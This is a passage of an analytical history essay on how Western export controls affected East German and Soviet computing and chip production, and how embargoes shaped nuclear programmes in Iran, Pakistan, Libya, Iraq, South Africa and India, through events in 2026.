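
East Germany relied on exports of machinery, which increasingly needed processors and memory chips. According to a German history published by Eulenspiegel, the country changed its policy in 1976, when stagnation in microelectronics was endangering these exports. The following year the ruling party's Central Committee called for faster development and production of chips.

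The SED (1981), East Germany's ruling party, announced at its congress that East German and Soviet engineers were working on a 64K memory chip. East Germany began series production in 1987. The West was making 256K chips by 1984. If each generation of chips took three years, the West had 64K chips by about 1981, six years before East Germany.

By 1988 the cost had divided the leadership. Erich Honecker, who led the party, and Günter Mittag, who ran its economic policy, put the dispute before the Politburo in *Die „Schürer-Mittag-Kontroverse“ im SED-Politbüro, Mai 1988* (Mittag and Honecker, 1988). Their papers contain a memorandum by Gerhard Schürer, who headed the State Planning Commission, and Mittag's reply.

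Schürer reported that East Germany was investing about 15 billion marks in microelectronics between 1986 and 1990, including 2.5 to 3 billion Valutamarks, its accounting unit for dealings in Western currency. Another 10 billion marks would go on introducing computers and computer-aided design. The microelectronics investment averaged 3 billion marks a year, equal to about 7 per cent of all industrial investment in 1988. Schürer wanted to modernise the existing chip factories but build no new ones for the time being, and to give more money to machinery makers with profitable exports.

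Mittag rejected this as "incomprehensible" and wrong. His best argument was that East Germany could not depend on anyone else for chips. In 1987 the Soviet Union had promised electronic components worth 607 million marks and delivered 363 million, or 60 per cent. Components from the West had cost 481 million Valutamarks over six years.

The second figure can also support Schürer. It comes to about 80 million Valutamarks a year, while the investment programme was using 500 to 600 million a year. East Germany was spending at least six times as much Western currency on learning to make chips as on buying them. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Mittag, because the import bill would have been higher without domestic production, and the embargo made some chips impossible to buy legally.

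They also disagreed about exports. Schürer said that electronics sold at a profit in socialist countries only because prices there were above world levels, and that sales in the West needed large subsidies. Mittag replied with figures for how much the state earned on goods worth 100 marks at domestic prices:

| Goods and market | Earned per 100 marks |
|---|---|
| Computers, socialist countries | 442 marks |
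| Chips, socialist countries | 202 marks |
| All electrical and electronic goods, the West | 95 marks |
| Equipment for printing circuit patterns on chips, the West | 294 marks |

These figures do not refute Schürer. The loss in the West looks small, but it is an average across all electrical goods, so it is weak evidence about chips. The embargo probably contributed to the profits in the East, because it left customers there with few other suppliers. East Germany did have one product that sold well in the West, the optical equipment used in making chips.

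Schürer's memorandum gives a clearer example of a bad substitute. A proposal to make video recorders required investing 460 million marks. In the first year, each recorder would still have needed imported parts worth 800 Valutamarks, while a finished recorder from abroad cost 450 to 500. Mittag agreed that this made no economic sense.

Meanwhile the government was pursuing a more advanced, one-megabit memory chip. Heinz Nixdorf MuseumsForum's *Speicherbaustein U61000C* dates the order for it to 1986. The developers presented what was supposed to be the chip to Honecker on 12 September 1988, but some of the staff had secretly swapped it for a similar part shortly before. The occasion was symbolic, since the country had begun series production of 64K chips, with a sixteenth of the capacity, only the year before.

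Mass-producing the one-megabit chip would have required much more than a working sample. Mittag and Honecker list 84 types of equipment for making it. East Germany had agreed to develop 29 of them, the Soviet Union 33 and other allies seven, which left 15 without a maker in the bloc.

In October 1989, with the state close to insolvency, *Analyse der ökonomischen Lage der DDR mit Schlußfolgerungen* (Schürer, Beil and colleagues, 1989) gave the new party leader a franker account. It described East Germany as one of the few countries that had mastered the production of chips and much of the equipment needed to make them. But it also reported that the country's microelectronic products cost several times the international level, and that the state was spending over 3 billion marks a year to subsidise their use and export. The subsidy was about as large as the annual investment.

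They partly blamed the range of products, which was too wide because the allies had not divided the work properly. For example, the Soviet Union began delivering its own version of the 64K chip to East Germany in 1987, the year East German series production started. Each country had to pay to learn how to make the same chip, and neither had the combined market to itself. But the Soviet Union's failure to deliver in 1987 gave East Germany good reason not to rely on its ally.

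According to the weekly Jungle World, the billions spent on the chip and on training specialists still gave the Dresden area an advantage after reunification. Companies wanted to invest where the engineers already lived, and the area became the core of what is now called Silicon Saxony.

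## Whether the embargo or the Soviet economy caused the lag

Soviet-bloc copies of American computers and chips appeared three to nine years after the originals. The embargo could have caused this lag only if it kept useful technology out, but a great deal of it got in.

### What the Soviet Union obtained

Soviet officials often began by trying to buy what they wanted. Goodman reports that they even tried to purchase ENIAC, the large American electronic computer completed in 1946. The first Western computer they obtained was a British Elliott 802, in 1959. The CIA's *Soviet Acquisitions of Western Technology and Its National Security Implications* (1982) describes a more organised system, in which the State Committee for Science and Technology set aside scarce Western currency for legal purchases with military uses. When it could not get something openly, it asked the intelligence services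 to obtain it in secret.

Legal buying became easier in the 1970s during détente, when relations between Washington and Moscow improved. CoCom refused very few of the exceptions its members requested. *Hard Then, Harder Now* describes two sales that looked worse in hindsight. The Nixon administration let the American firm Bryant Grinder sell machines for making precision ball bearings, which probably helped the Soviets guide their ballistic missiles more accurately. The Kama River truck plant used Western equipment, and some of its trucks went to the Soviet units that invaded Afghanistan in 1979.

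The KGB set up Directorate T in 1963 to acquire Western technology and help Soviet factories make integrated circuits. By the early 1980s, according to Lind and Mastanduno, about a thousand KGB officers worldwide had orders to steal technology. Some 60 worked from the Soviet consulate near Silicon Valley. John McMahon, the CIA's deputy director, said in 1982 that Soviet intelligence services had supplied about 75 per cent of the militarily significant Western technology in Soviet hands. His figure includes material they collected openly as well as material they stole.

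Private smugglers supplied much of the rest of the equipment. Galeev and Sastry mention two large diversions of American equipment. Between 1977 and 1980, a ring run by the West German businessman Werner Bruchhausen shipped machinery for making chips, and in 1983 smugglers diverted a DEC VAX. They write that these cases directly helped Soviet missile and aerospace designers, but do not explain how. A design office could certainly use a single VAX for years, but the Soviet computer industry needed much more than a sample, and it did not begin series production of its own VAX-compatible machine until 1987.

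The Toshiba–Kongsberg sale of milling machines for submarine propellers needed little concealment. The sellers did not route the equipment through a third country. Norway's trade ministry listed its part of the order as spare parts for a civilian plant, and Japan's ministry registered the machines as older models that CoCom did not control. Between 1982 and 1984 the suppliers updated the software at the Soviet site. Lind and Mastanduno explain that Toshiba had turned Soviet buyers away before, but reconsidered after learning that French firms were selling similar equipment in breach of the rules. The French argued that their machines were only "slightly above" CoCom's limits and that CoCom "did not work very well". Washington imposed trade sanctions on the Japanese and Norwegian companies. Galeev and Sastry know of no other diversion that provoked such a strong American response.

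### Did the American lead halve?

The best-known estimate of what the Soviet Union gained by collecting Western technology is in the Pentagon's 1985 paper on the subject. The paper put the American lead in microelectronics at 10 to 12 years in the mid-1970s and four to six years a decade later, and attributed most of the narrowing to Western manufacturing equipment. Lind and Mastanduno trace the estimate to the Farewell documents, which an engineer from Directorate T had given to the West. American officials also learned from the documents what Moscow was looking for, and in some cases used this knowledge to supply sabotaged equipment and faulty designs.

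The officials who published the estimate wanted tighter controls. The CIA probably prepared the paper in which it appeared, judging by *Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates* (Gates, 1985). Gates, then in charge of analysis at the CIA, sent copies of the paper to a director at the Heritage Foundation, a Senate aide and another contact on 18 September 1985, the day it came out. He told them that the organisation behind it had not identified itself, but that they might find "the graphics and style familiar". The Pentagon was sending thousands of copies to defence contractors and foreign governments.

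Much of the detail is still believable because it comes from records that Soviet officials kept for their own use. Between 1976 and 1980, Soviet collectors obtained more than 30,000 pieces of military and dual-use hardware and over 400,000 technical documents. Weapons designers used about half the hardware and a fifth of the documents. About 70 per cent of the items the Soviets valued most were probably classified or under export control in the West. The controls therefore covered roughly the right things, but they had not stopped the Soviets from obtaining these items.

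Soviet industries reported savings of 1.4 billion roubles in research costs over the five years. The American analysts considered this total conservative, although they warned that Soviet managers tended to inflate such savings to make themselves look important. In one case, Soviet engineers estimated that documents on the radar of the American F-18 fighter had saved them five years and 35 million roubles. Despite such savings, the analysts concluded that the basic time needed to field advanced Soviet weapons had stayed about the same, so the stolen designs mainly made the weapons better.

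The estimate of the lead in years is weaker evidence than the Soviet records, because the records give figures for requests, documents and roubles, while the estimate appears beside them without a calculation. It is also hard to reconcile with three other American estimates, one from Maurice Mountain, who had directed the Defense Department's export-control work, and two from the CIA report of March 1985.

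| Estimate by | Period | Field | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon paper | Mid-1970s | Microelectronics | 10–12 years |
| Mountain | 1978 | Electronics | 2–5 years |
| CIA | Late 1984 | Microprocessors | 4–6 years |
| CIA | Late 1984 | Memory chips | 3–5 years |
| Pentagon paper | 1985 | Microelectronics | 4–6 years |

The Pentagon's figure for 1985 agrees well with the CIA's, but the earlier figure is doubtful. If Mountain was right about 1978, the lead shrank from 10 to 12 years to five or less within about three years and then stopped shrinking. The dates of individual chips do not show the lead halving either. Soviet counterparts of American microprocessors that appeared from 1977 to 1979 were three to five years late, and those from 1981 to 1983 were four to seven years late.

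One possible explanation is that the Pentagon allowed for quality and production volume in the 1970s figure but not in the 1985 one. The CIA thought including them would add at least several years to the American lead in late 1984, which would cancel much of the apparent change.

The claim that Western equipment helped Soviet chipmakers a great deal is more credible. By the Pentagon's count, they acquired more than 2,500 major pieces of it from the early 1970s to the early 1980s. In a single year, their acquisitions included 30 crystal pullers, which grow the silicon for chips, and 99 of the furnaces used to treat it. A secret American assessment in the CIA's *Declassification Review of NIE 11-12-83, Volumes I and II* also called Western technology a major factor in Soviet advances in microelectronics and computers since the early 1970s. That assessment was not meant to persuade the public,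 though it drew on much the same intelligence as the Pentagon. The Soviets could have made large advances without halving the American lead, because American firms were advancing too.

### How much time the controls may have bought

Mountain thought that controls on electronics had contributed to the American lead of two to five years. That figure was the whole lead, and he did not say how much of it the controls had produced, so it is not an estimate of what the embargo achieved, though it is sometimes taken as one. He had also run the controls, which gave him an interest in giving them some of the credit.

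The economist Philip Hanson had no such interest. According to Lind and Mastanduno, his 1981 book on Soviet trade with the West concluded that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military power because it helped to delay technical progress. Hanson also described how badly the Soviet chemical industry used its imported equipment, so he was well aware of the country's internal problems. His conclusion deserves more weight than Mountain's number, even though he gave no number of years.

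Hanson's judgement was about the military, where the embargo may well have mattered more than in the civilian economy. Weapons programmes got money, equipment and the best engineers first, so they were more likely to be held up by the lack of a machine they could not buy. An ordinary factory could have received the same machine and left it idle because it had no programmer.

The CIA report of March 1985 partly supports this. The agency's analysts believed that the Soviet Union had enough computers for high-priority projects that needed only a few. However, the lack of supercomputers and good magnetic disks limited work on missile defence and on large systems for commanding forces in real time. Other users faced shortages and delays, which the analysts expected to seriously hinder the modernisation of Soviet industry.

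Some evidence also suggests that enforcement made a difference. The CIA reported in 1982 that lax enforcement had let the Soviets catch up faster than expected in using integrated circuits in weapons. If leaks sped up their progress, a tighter embargo should have slowed it. But the agency was comparing Soviet progress with its own forecast, which may have been too low.

### Failures inside the Soviet system

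The CIA analysts gave nine reasons for the Soviet lag in computers, and the embargo was not one of them. Several concerned planning. A new computer usually needs design changes once production starts, but the central plan left factories little room to change parts or suppliers, so essential components often ran short. Like Goodman, the analysts blamed production quotas and weak incentives to innovate. Institutes designed computers without working closely with the factories that would build them, and sometimes had to redesign a machine to suit the factory.

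Other causes were political. Secrecy about anything with a possible military use kept engineers from learning what colleagues elsewhere had already done, so they repeated the work. Ministries and institutes quarrelled over who controlled what. Some officials feared that people would use computers for "antirevolutionary activity" or to get round the state's control of information, and that fear limited who could use them.

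Customer service was so poor that many computers did much less work than they could have. Goodman found that replacing a faulty part, which took hours or at most days in the United States, could take a year in the Soviet Union. He quotes a Soviet account of an agricultural institute in Uzbekistan that had kept its ES-1020 for three years in a room without air conditioning. The lack of air conditioning, which had nothing to do with CoCom, made the computer overheat repeatedly, and the institute used its machinery for three hours a day when the norm was 15.

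Soviet buyers also wasted some of the technology that smugglers and trade officials could get. Ministries and factories often outbid one another for the same Western computers. Galeev and Sastry conclude that this competition created artificial shortages and kept the government from sending scarce computers where they mattered most.

The CIA's list of causes partly overlaps with the embargo. One of the nine causes was a lag in computer-aided design and manufacturing, which the analysts blamed partly on a lack of good computers. They also pointed to shortages of modern instruments and test equipment. Western governments were restricting sales of these same products, so the lag in computer-aided design could have resulted from a late start, the embargo or both.

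The plated-wire memory factory at Yerevan comes closer to separating the two causes, because there the embargo had failed completely. The Japanese sellers had supplied enough documentation to build duplicates, and the plant's rated capacity was higher than that of the plants in Japan, as the Soviet contract required. Yet poor Soviet metals kept early output below 5 per cent of that capacity. Access to technology was clearly not enough. But the figures cover only the start of production, and plated-wire memory was an unusual product that cost about a dollar per bit when most alternatives cost pennies or less. The Kama River plant, which also relied on Western equipment, did produce trucks that the army could use.

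### Before the controls and after they eased

If the embargo had been the main cause of the lag, the Soviet computer industry should have kept up reasonably well until 1958, when CoCom began controlling computer exports.

At least at first, the Soviet Union was better at designing computers than at producing them. Goodman estimates that by 1961 Soviet engineers had developed almost two dozen models of digital computer, but that factories had made only a few hundred machines of the models that went into series production. Soviet industry was good at making analogue computers, which represent numbers by voltages or currents, and these suited much of the engineering work of the time. Neither industry nor the armed forces saw a great need for large numbers of digital computers. Goodman believes that the military could have had better transistor computers before 1964 if it had pressed for them.

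The shortage of computers therefore began before the embargo on them could have had much effect. CoCom may already have been restricting some parts and tools that a computer factory needed, but weak demand at home explains the low output better. This evidence applies less to later decades, because once Soviet leaders decided in the 1960s that they wanted thousands of computers, being unable to buy them mattered more.

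Levin and colleagues note that the gap did not close when controls were eased in the 1970s. Closing it in a decade of easier trade would have been difficult, but the lag in mainframes did not even shrink. The second ES series, which the bloc developed during détente, was about as late as the first. The lag also did not clearly grow in the early 1980s, when controls were stricter.

This counts against a large effect on mainframes, but there are two problems with it. Computers take years to develop, so the machines that appeared in the early 1980s were largely the product of decisions made before the rules changed. Washington also only loosened the embargo during détente, so we can't tell from the 1970s what would have happened if it had been lifted. A computer on CoCom's list still needed a special exception, and Levin and colleagues themselves cite a figure that 85 per cent of trade between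 the two countries was in farm goods that needed no export licence.

Keeping the lag steady was also an achievement of sorts, because IBM was improving its products quickly and Soviet designers had to improve theirs about as fast to stay seven years behind. The imports of the 1970s may have helped keep the gap from growing.

Levin and colleagues add that even studies designed to measure how export controls affected Soviet technology found no substantial evidence of a large effect. This finding is less persuasive because such an effect is hard to detect. A secret CIA paper described the harm that technology transfers had done to Western security as "difficult-to-measure, but identifiable". The benefit of preventing transfers must be at least as hard to measure, since the analyst has to imagine what the Soviet Union would have done with goods it never received.

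### Western Europe, Japan and the Soviet allies

Britain's computer industry also fell behind the American one, although Britain was not under embargo. According to Goodman, Britain was a strong second to the United States in the early 1950s, and West Germany, France and Sweden had also built working computers. By the mid-1960s the American lead was overwhelming. Most of these countries' computer makers struggled against American companies even in their home markets and with some government protection. In the late 1970s IBM was the main supplier for about half the world's general-purpose computer installations.

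Almost everyone therefore shared part of the Soviet lag behind IBM. A fair test of either the embargo or central planning would compare Soviet computers with British or French ones. Comparing them only with the best American machines exaggerates the harm both did.

The comparison has a weakness, because European customers did not have to wait for European manufacturers. A French bank could get an IBM computer soon after it came out, even if French industry was years behind. Under the embargo, Soviet users could not do the same unless CoCom granted an exception or they got a machine through smugglers.

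Even without an embargo, the Soviet Union would probably not have filled its offices with IBM machines as France did. Goodman argues that Soviet leaders chose to keep their distance from the American-dominated computer industry because they wanted to be independent in a strategic technology. They also restricted foreign travel by their specialists, which blocked one of the best ways to learn, and they had little Western currency to spend.

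Japan's chip industry had also started behind the American one, but by late 1984 Japanese firms were making the same generation of memory chips as their American rivals, years ahead of Soviet factories. Japan could buy American technology and sell its products worldwide, and its companies had to compete for customers. The Soviet Union had none of these advantages. Japan's success shows that a follower could catch up, but not which of the missing advantages held the Soviet Union back.

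The best case for blaming Soviet management is East Germany, which faced the same embargo and had a similar planning system but built the best of the early ES computers, so skill evidently mattered a lot. But East Germany was also less isolated than the Soviet Union and had some Western help and components. Goodman thought that some of the allies might be more capable than the Soviet Union for their size, and that closer contact with Western specialists was probably one of the main reasons. East Germany also didn't do well at everything, since its 64K memory chips came no sooner than the Soviet ones.

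Poland's ES-1032 is the most direct evidence that Soviet computers suffered from a lack of Western components. It owed much of its advantage over comparable Soviet machines to genuine American chips.

CoCom may not have been wholly responsible, because the Soviet Defence Ministry banned foreign components. The ban would have stopped designers from following the Polish example even if American chips had been freely on sale. It was a Soviet decision, but it was also a sensible precaution, because the embargo had given the ministry good reason to expect that foreign suppliers could be ordered to stop selling at any time.

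### After 1989

When communist rule ended and trade opened up, buyers in Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union turned to imported computers, and much of the bloc's own computer industry collapsed. This seems to support the view that the economic system caused the lag, because factories that had spent two decades learning to make computers could not survive once their customers had a choice.

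East German planners had seen the problem coming, as their October 1989 report on the high cost of the country's chips shows. The embargo had hidden some of this weakness by keeping cheaper and better foreign products from the bloc's customers, much as a high tariff would have. It therefore protected the factories from competition while depriving them of equipment.

The collapse shows that the factories were uncompetitive, but not why. A chip plant that had gone without the best equipment for 20 years would have struggled as soon as trade opened, even with excellent managers. At about the same time as the factories lost their protection, their subsidies and military orders also shrank, and the trading system that had linked the Soviet Union with its allies broke up.

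A better test would be whether the engineers did well once they could buy any equipment they wanted. The later growth of the chip industry around Dresden suggests that some did. But the embargo and the planned economy ended for them at almost the same time, and outside companies also brought in new investment, so it is hard to tell which change helped.

### Where the seven years went

The history of the first ES computers puts a rough limit on how much delay the embargo could have caused in one important case. They reached customers seven years after IBM delivered its first System/360 machines in 1965. Nearly three of those years had passed before the Soviet government assigned the first models to design teams at the end of 1967.

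Those three years were due more to slow decisions than to the embargo. Engineers spent the remaining four years designing the machines, writing new microcode, adapting the software and finding enough working chips. IBM's engineers could have shortened each task, but the work would still have taken time. The embargo therefore probably accounts for less than four years of the lag in first deliveries, and perhaps much less.

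Even this limit depends on assumptions about what Soviet officials would have done. If IBM's help had been available, they might have decided sooner, and they would have avoided the 1969 dispute over switching to a European-made design. But they might also have spent years haggling over a licence.

The limit also leaves out quantity, where the Soviet bloc did far worse because its factories lacked chips and disk drives. Better Western equipment would have raised output, and so would giving managers a reason to make disk drives. Adding the two effects would be misleading because each depended on the other. Good equipment achieved little in a badly run factory, and even well-run factories could not get it.

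IBM and the Soviet radio ministry discussed cooperating in the mid-1970s, which might have shown whether the embargo or the Soviet economy caused the lag, but Washington never approved the cooperation. With IBM's engineers on site, Soviet factories might have learned to build computers quickly, or they might have done no better than Yerevan did with its Japanese plant.

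## Iran and other states under nuclear-related embargoes

Soviet computer designers were trying to catch up with IBM, which kept releasing better machines. A government that wants a nuclear weapon has a fixed target, because a simple bomb needs the same kind of uranium today as it did in 1945. Several states under embargo tried to make that uranium. Pakistan built an arsenal, while Libya spent its money and got little more than imported parts.

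Only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share to as much as 5 per cent for power stations and to about 90 per cent for weapons. A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas very fast, which separates the lighter uranium-235 from the heavier atoms. Separative work units (SWU) measure the effort this separation takes, and a centrifuge's productivity is the number of SWU it delivers in a year.

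### Iran's first centrifuges

From 1960, the United States, Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had an understanding to keep centrifuge technology secret. The National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, notes that this did not stop A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist. While working in the Netherlands in the 1970s, Khan stole designs from Urenco, the enrichment company that the three European countries had set up. He took the designs to Pakistan and later sold them to other governments through a private network of dealers.

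Khan's network sent Iran incomplete centrifuge drawings and some components in the late 1980s, then a fuller set in the mid-1990s, along with drawings for a second, better model (Voûte and Lincy, 2021, *Beyond the IR-1*). According to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, Iran obtained about 2,000 components and some partly assembled machines between 1985 and 2002, from the network and through its own purchases.

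Iranian engineers did not run a centrifuge successfully until the late 1990s. Outside groups exposed the programme in August 2002, and Iran confirmed in February 2003 that it was building two enrichment plants. By then, Iran had been working on the programme in secret for more than 15 years, according to *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* in Physics Today. The first large group of machines produced enriched uranium in April 2006. By November 2007, Iran had nearly 3,000 centrifuges running at Natanz, its main enrichment site.

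Iran therefore took about 20 years to get from the first drawings to a working plant, and export controls can explain only part of that. For much of the first decade, its engineers had an incomplete design. Iran also suspended enrichment for most of the time between late 2003 and early 2006, while it negotiated with Britain, France and Germany. The Security Council did not ban sales of enrichment equipment to Iran until December 2006, after the first machines were running. Before that, Iran had to get round the export controls of individual countries and hide what it was doing, which would have made it hard to ask manufacturers why a part did not work.

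The first model, the IR-1, was also a poor machine to copy. Montgomery writes in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* that Urenco had already abandoned the design when Khan stole it. The plans contained mistakes and left out the reasons for the design choices, and some of the parts that Khan's network supplied were used or broken. Bucy's task force had described this gap between a product and the know-how behind it in 1976. Iran claimed that an IR-1 could deliver two to three SWU a year, but Voûte and Lincy estimate about 0.8 from the output that inspectors recorded.

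Iran's centrifuges were also easier to sabotage because Iran had bought a design that foreign intelligence services knew. In 2010 the Stuxnet computer worm attacked the control system at Natanz, and Montgomery thinks knowledge of the design helped the attackers.

### Better machines, and the imports behind them

The second Pakistani design used a special high-strength steel. An Iranian contractor told the IAEA that he had simplified the design because of the limits on what Iran could manufacture. His version used carbon fibre instead, but good carbon fibre was also a controlled import that was hard to buy.

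In 2011 Iran announced that it could make its own carbon fibre, but its buyers kept looking abroad for high-grade fibre, and for the machines that shape it, until at least 2013. Similarly, Iran told the IAEA in 2008 that it was learning to make vacuum equipment, but five years later it was still trying to buy foreign pressure sensors. UN experts reported in 2011 that Iran wanted goods from the best suppliers, even in countries with strict export controls, and they listed critical items that it could not yet produce. Some buyers asked for materials just below the quality that would require an export licence.

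Iran may have made these purchases even though it had products of its own. Its carbon fibre, for example, may have been too weak or too scarce, much as the Soviet copies of Texas Instruments chips were. Much of the evidence comes from prosecutions, which cover only the buyers who were caught. Voûte and Lincy conclude that sanctions and trade restrictions slowed Iran's centrifuge work but mattered less as its own industry improved. By 2021 they doubted that getting the items on the UN list was still a serious obstacle. They do not estimate how many years of delay the restrictions caused.

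The newer models were several times as productive as the first. The table lists the four models that Iran installed in large numbers and their status in late May 2025, according to Iran Watch's *Iran's Centrifuges* (2025).

| Model | First tested with uranium | Estimated SWU a year | Installed | Enriching uranium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IR-1 | Late 1990s | 0.8 | 7,260 | 7,260 |
| IR-2m | 2009 | 4–5 | 7,060 | 5,666 |
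| IR-4 | 2009 | 4–5 | 4,321 | 2,489 |
| IR-6 | 2013 | 6–10 | 3,256 | 2,552 |

The upper figure for the IR-6 is Iran's own claim, and Iran Watch estimated many of the totals from averages. Even with the lower estimates, the IR-1s were 40 per cent of the machines enriching uranium but provided only about a tenth of the capacity.

The IR-2m took 11 years to get from its first test to regular production, in November 2020. The later part of that delay was mainly due to negotiation, which kept the machines idle for several years. Export controls had not stopped Iran from building them, and by August 2013 it had installed about a thousand at Natanz, though it did not enrich uranium with them. Under its 2015 agreement with the United States and five other powers, Iran could use them only for research. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran began breaking the agreement's limits the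 following year.

CISSM (2023), a security studies centre at the University of Maryland, sees the same pattern more widely. It argues that cooperative nuclear controls, in which countries accept shared limits, were weaker than some people wanted but lasted longer and worked better than simply denying technology. The Iranian agreement fits the claim about weakness better than the claim about durability and effectiveness, because its limits held for only a few years.

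### Iran since the 2025 strikes

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States soon joined. *Explainer-The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the 12-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating. The two governments said Iran was getting too close to being able to make a weapon. The IAEA said it had no credible sign of a coordinated weapons programme. It estimated that when the bombing started, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent, which by the agency's standard would be enough for ten weapons if enriched further.

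The Institute for Science and International Security, an American think tank, estimated that the strikes had put nearly 22,000 centrifuges out of action, almost exactly the number Iran Watch had counted as installed. The institute also believed that the bombing had badly damaged Iran's ability to make new ones, according to Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025). Iranian officials said they had stopped enriching uranium because of the damage, but the Arms Control Association wrote in *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* that the uranium already enriched to 60 per cent had probably survived.

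Nobody outside Iran knows how many centrifuges were in storage at the time. The IAEA (2025) explains that Iran removed the agency's monitoring equipment in June 2022, which left a permanent gap in the agency's records of centrifuge production. This makes it hard to judge an Israeli intelligence estimate that the Wall Street Journal published in July 2026. According to Adelson's Hebrew-language article for Ynet (2026), Israeli analysts believed that Iran had moved thousands of centrifuges deep inside Pickaxe Mountain, less than two kilometres from Natanz, after the 2025 war. The think tank's figure covers only installed machines, so both estimates could be right.

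A second war began on 28 February 2026, and Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) confirms that it brought further attacks on nuclear sites. In August, experts cited in Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) thought Iran might still have enough uranium enriched to 60 per cent for up to ten bombs. In October, Vice President JD Vance demanded a "meaningful" cut in Iran's enrichment capacity as a condition for ending the war.

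Inspectors had not returned to the bombed sites by November 2026. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, reports that their only inspections in the previous quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power station. The IAEA was worried about a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, which Iran had declared on 12 June 2025. The agency had planned to inspect it the next day, when the bombing began. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held any nuclear material.

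*Iran’s nuclear industry will survive war and strikes* (2026), published by the state broadcaster Press TV, argues that no attack can erase the knowledge of the country's scientists. Voûte and Lincy, who want Iran's programme restrained, made a similar point in 2021, when they warned that a new agreement could not undo what Iranian engineers had learned. To enrich uranium, however, Iran would also need new machines, feed material and a safe place to put them.

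### Pakistan and Libya

Pakistan had the same stolen designs before Iran did. Its agents bought parts and machinery from European companies, often legally, because governments had not yet thought to control many of the items. Pakistan was producing weapons-grade uranium by the mid-1980s and tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

Pakistan is therefore the clearest success among the states that depended on foreign parts. Montgomery argues that it might have succeeded sooner without Khan's plans. Pakistani engineers had intended to build a simpler centrifuge but dropped it for the stolen design. That design needed parts that local factories could not make, and the engineers had to redo their plans for the whole plant. The final design took them six years. MIT engineer Scott Kemp estimates that countries that developed simpler machines on their own took two years on average.

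This comparison is somewhat unfair to Khan's design, because many of the countries in the two-year average had stronger industries than Pakistan and would probably have been quicker with any design. An easier machine is also less productive, so some of the time saved in the laboratory could have been spent building more centrifuges. Still, the comparison is a reason not to assume that stolen plans save time. The Soviet engineers who copied the BESM-6's American rivals knew that the originals worked well, while Khan's plans described a machine that its makers had abandoned.

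Libya, by contrast, bought designs, parts and equipment from the network in the late 1990s and early 2000s but never had a working enrichment plant. Khan said the Libyans and Iranians "didn't have the required infrastructure, the trained manpower or technical know-how." He had an interest in blaming his customers, but what happened in Libya supports his claim. Montgomery adds that Muammar Gaddafi's government may have wanted the programme partly as something to bargain away, which would have given its engineers less reason to hurry.

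Ordering parts abroad also exposed the buyers, because an order for identical parts from several countries was easier to spot than local production would have been. American and British intelligence services knew by 2000 that Khan was shipping equipment to Libya. In 2003 they tracked a consignment from the factory to a German-owned ship, the BBC China, and had it stopped. Libya gave up its programme that December. Measures of lag do not capture the greater risk of detection that came with diversion.

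North Korea, another of Khan's customers, made better use of what it bought. It chose the better of the two Pakistani centrifuge models and was probably making the parts itself by 2009. But it used plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 2006, so the centrifuges did not make that test happen sooner.

### Iraq and South Africa

A country that cannot get centrifuges can enrich uranium in other ways. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq turned to electromagnetic separation, which uses large magnets to sort the atoms. The United States had used this method to make uranium for the Hiroshima bomb and abandoned it soon after the war because other methods were much cheaper.

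The method suited Iraq because it was old. Much of the research was public, Iraqi factories could make some of the equipment, and exporters were not watching for orders related to a process that nobody used any more. UN inspectors were surprised to find it in 1991. The method had worked very well for getting round export controls, but after almost a decade Iraq had used it to make only small quantities of enriched uranium, mostly far below weapons grade.

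Coalition bombing in January 1991 ended the work, so no one can be sure what Iraq would have achieved with more time. Iraq had also started a centrifuge programme with help from German engineers, which suggests that its leaders were not confident in the older method. The Security Council's near-total embargo began in August 1990, too late to have caused the slow progress of the 1980s.

South Africa developed its own process for enriching uranium, which its prime minister announced in 1970. The process spun uranium gas through fixed tubes, and outsiders have argued about how much it drew on West German research. A pilot plant produced its first weapons-grade uranium in 1978. A fault shut the plant in August 1979, and it did not make highly enriched uranium again until July 1981. South Africa eventually built six bombs, and dismantled them around 1990 as apartheid was ending.

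The South African substitute was good enough for the generals, and it arrived about eight years after the announcement. The government was willing to pay almost any price per kilogram of enriched uranium for a few bombs. But the process used far more electricity than centrifuges did, and the larger plant that South Africa built to make fuel for power stations could not compete with cheaper suppliers on the world market. That plant closed in 1995.

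### India's rocket engine

Missile controls led to a longer delay in India. In 1991 India's space agency agreed to buy cryogenic rocket engines, and the technology to make them, from the Soviet Union. These engines burn hydrogen and oxygen stored as very cold liquids, and are especially good at lifting heavy satellites into high orbits. The United States objected that the sale would break the rules of the Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal group of supplier countries, and in 1992 it imposed sanctions on the Indian and Russian space agencies. In 1993 Russia agreed to sell India finished engines without the technology to make them.

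The compromise followed the distinction that Bucy's task force had drawn between products and know-how. India launched satellites with the Russian engines from 2001, but it had to learn to build its own. Its first flight with an Indian-made cryogenic engine failed in April 2010. The second succeeded in January 2014, more than 20 years after the original contract.

Indian critics never accepted the American reasoning, because a missile has to be ready to fire at short notice and a rocket whose fuel boils away at ordinary temperatures is badly suited to that. They suspected the United States wanted to protect its own launch companies. The refusal probably delayed India by several years. It can't have accounted for the full two decades, because even with Russian instruction Indian factories would have needed time to master the engine, and having finished engines to fly made building one in India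 less urgent.

### How many countries needed help?

Iran, Pakistan and Libya all bought centrifuge technology. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) investigated whether a country has to buy it. He examined the history of centrifuge development in 20 countries and once-secret studies by the American and British governments. He told MIT News that he also interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen programmes, including those of Pakistan and Iran.

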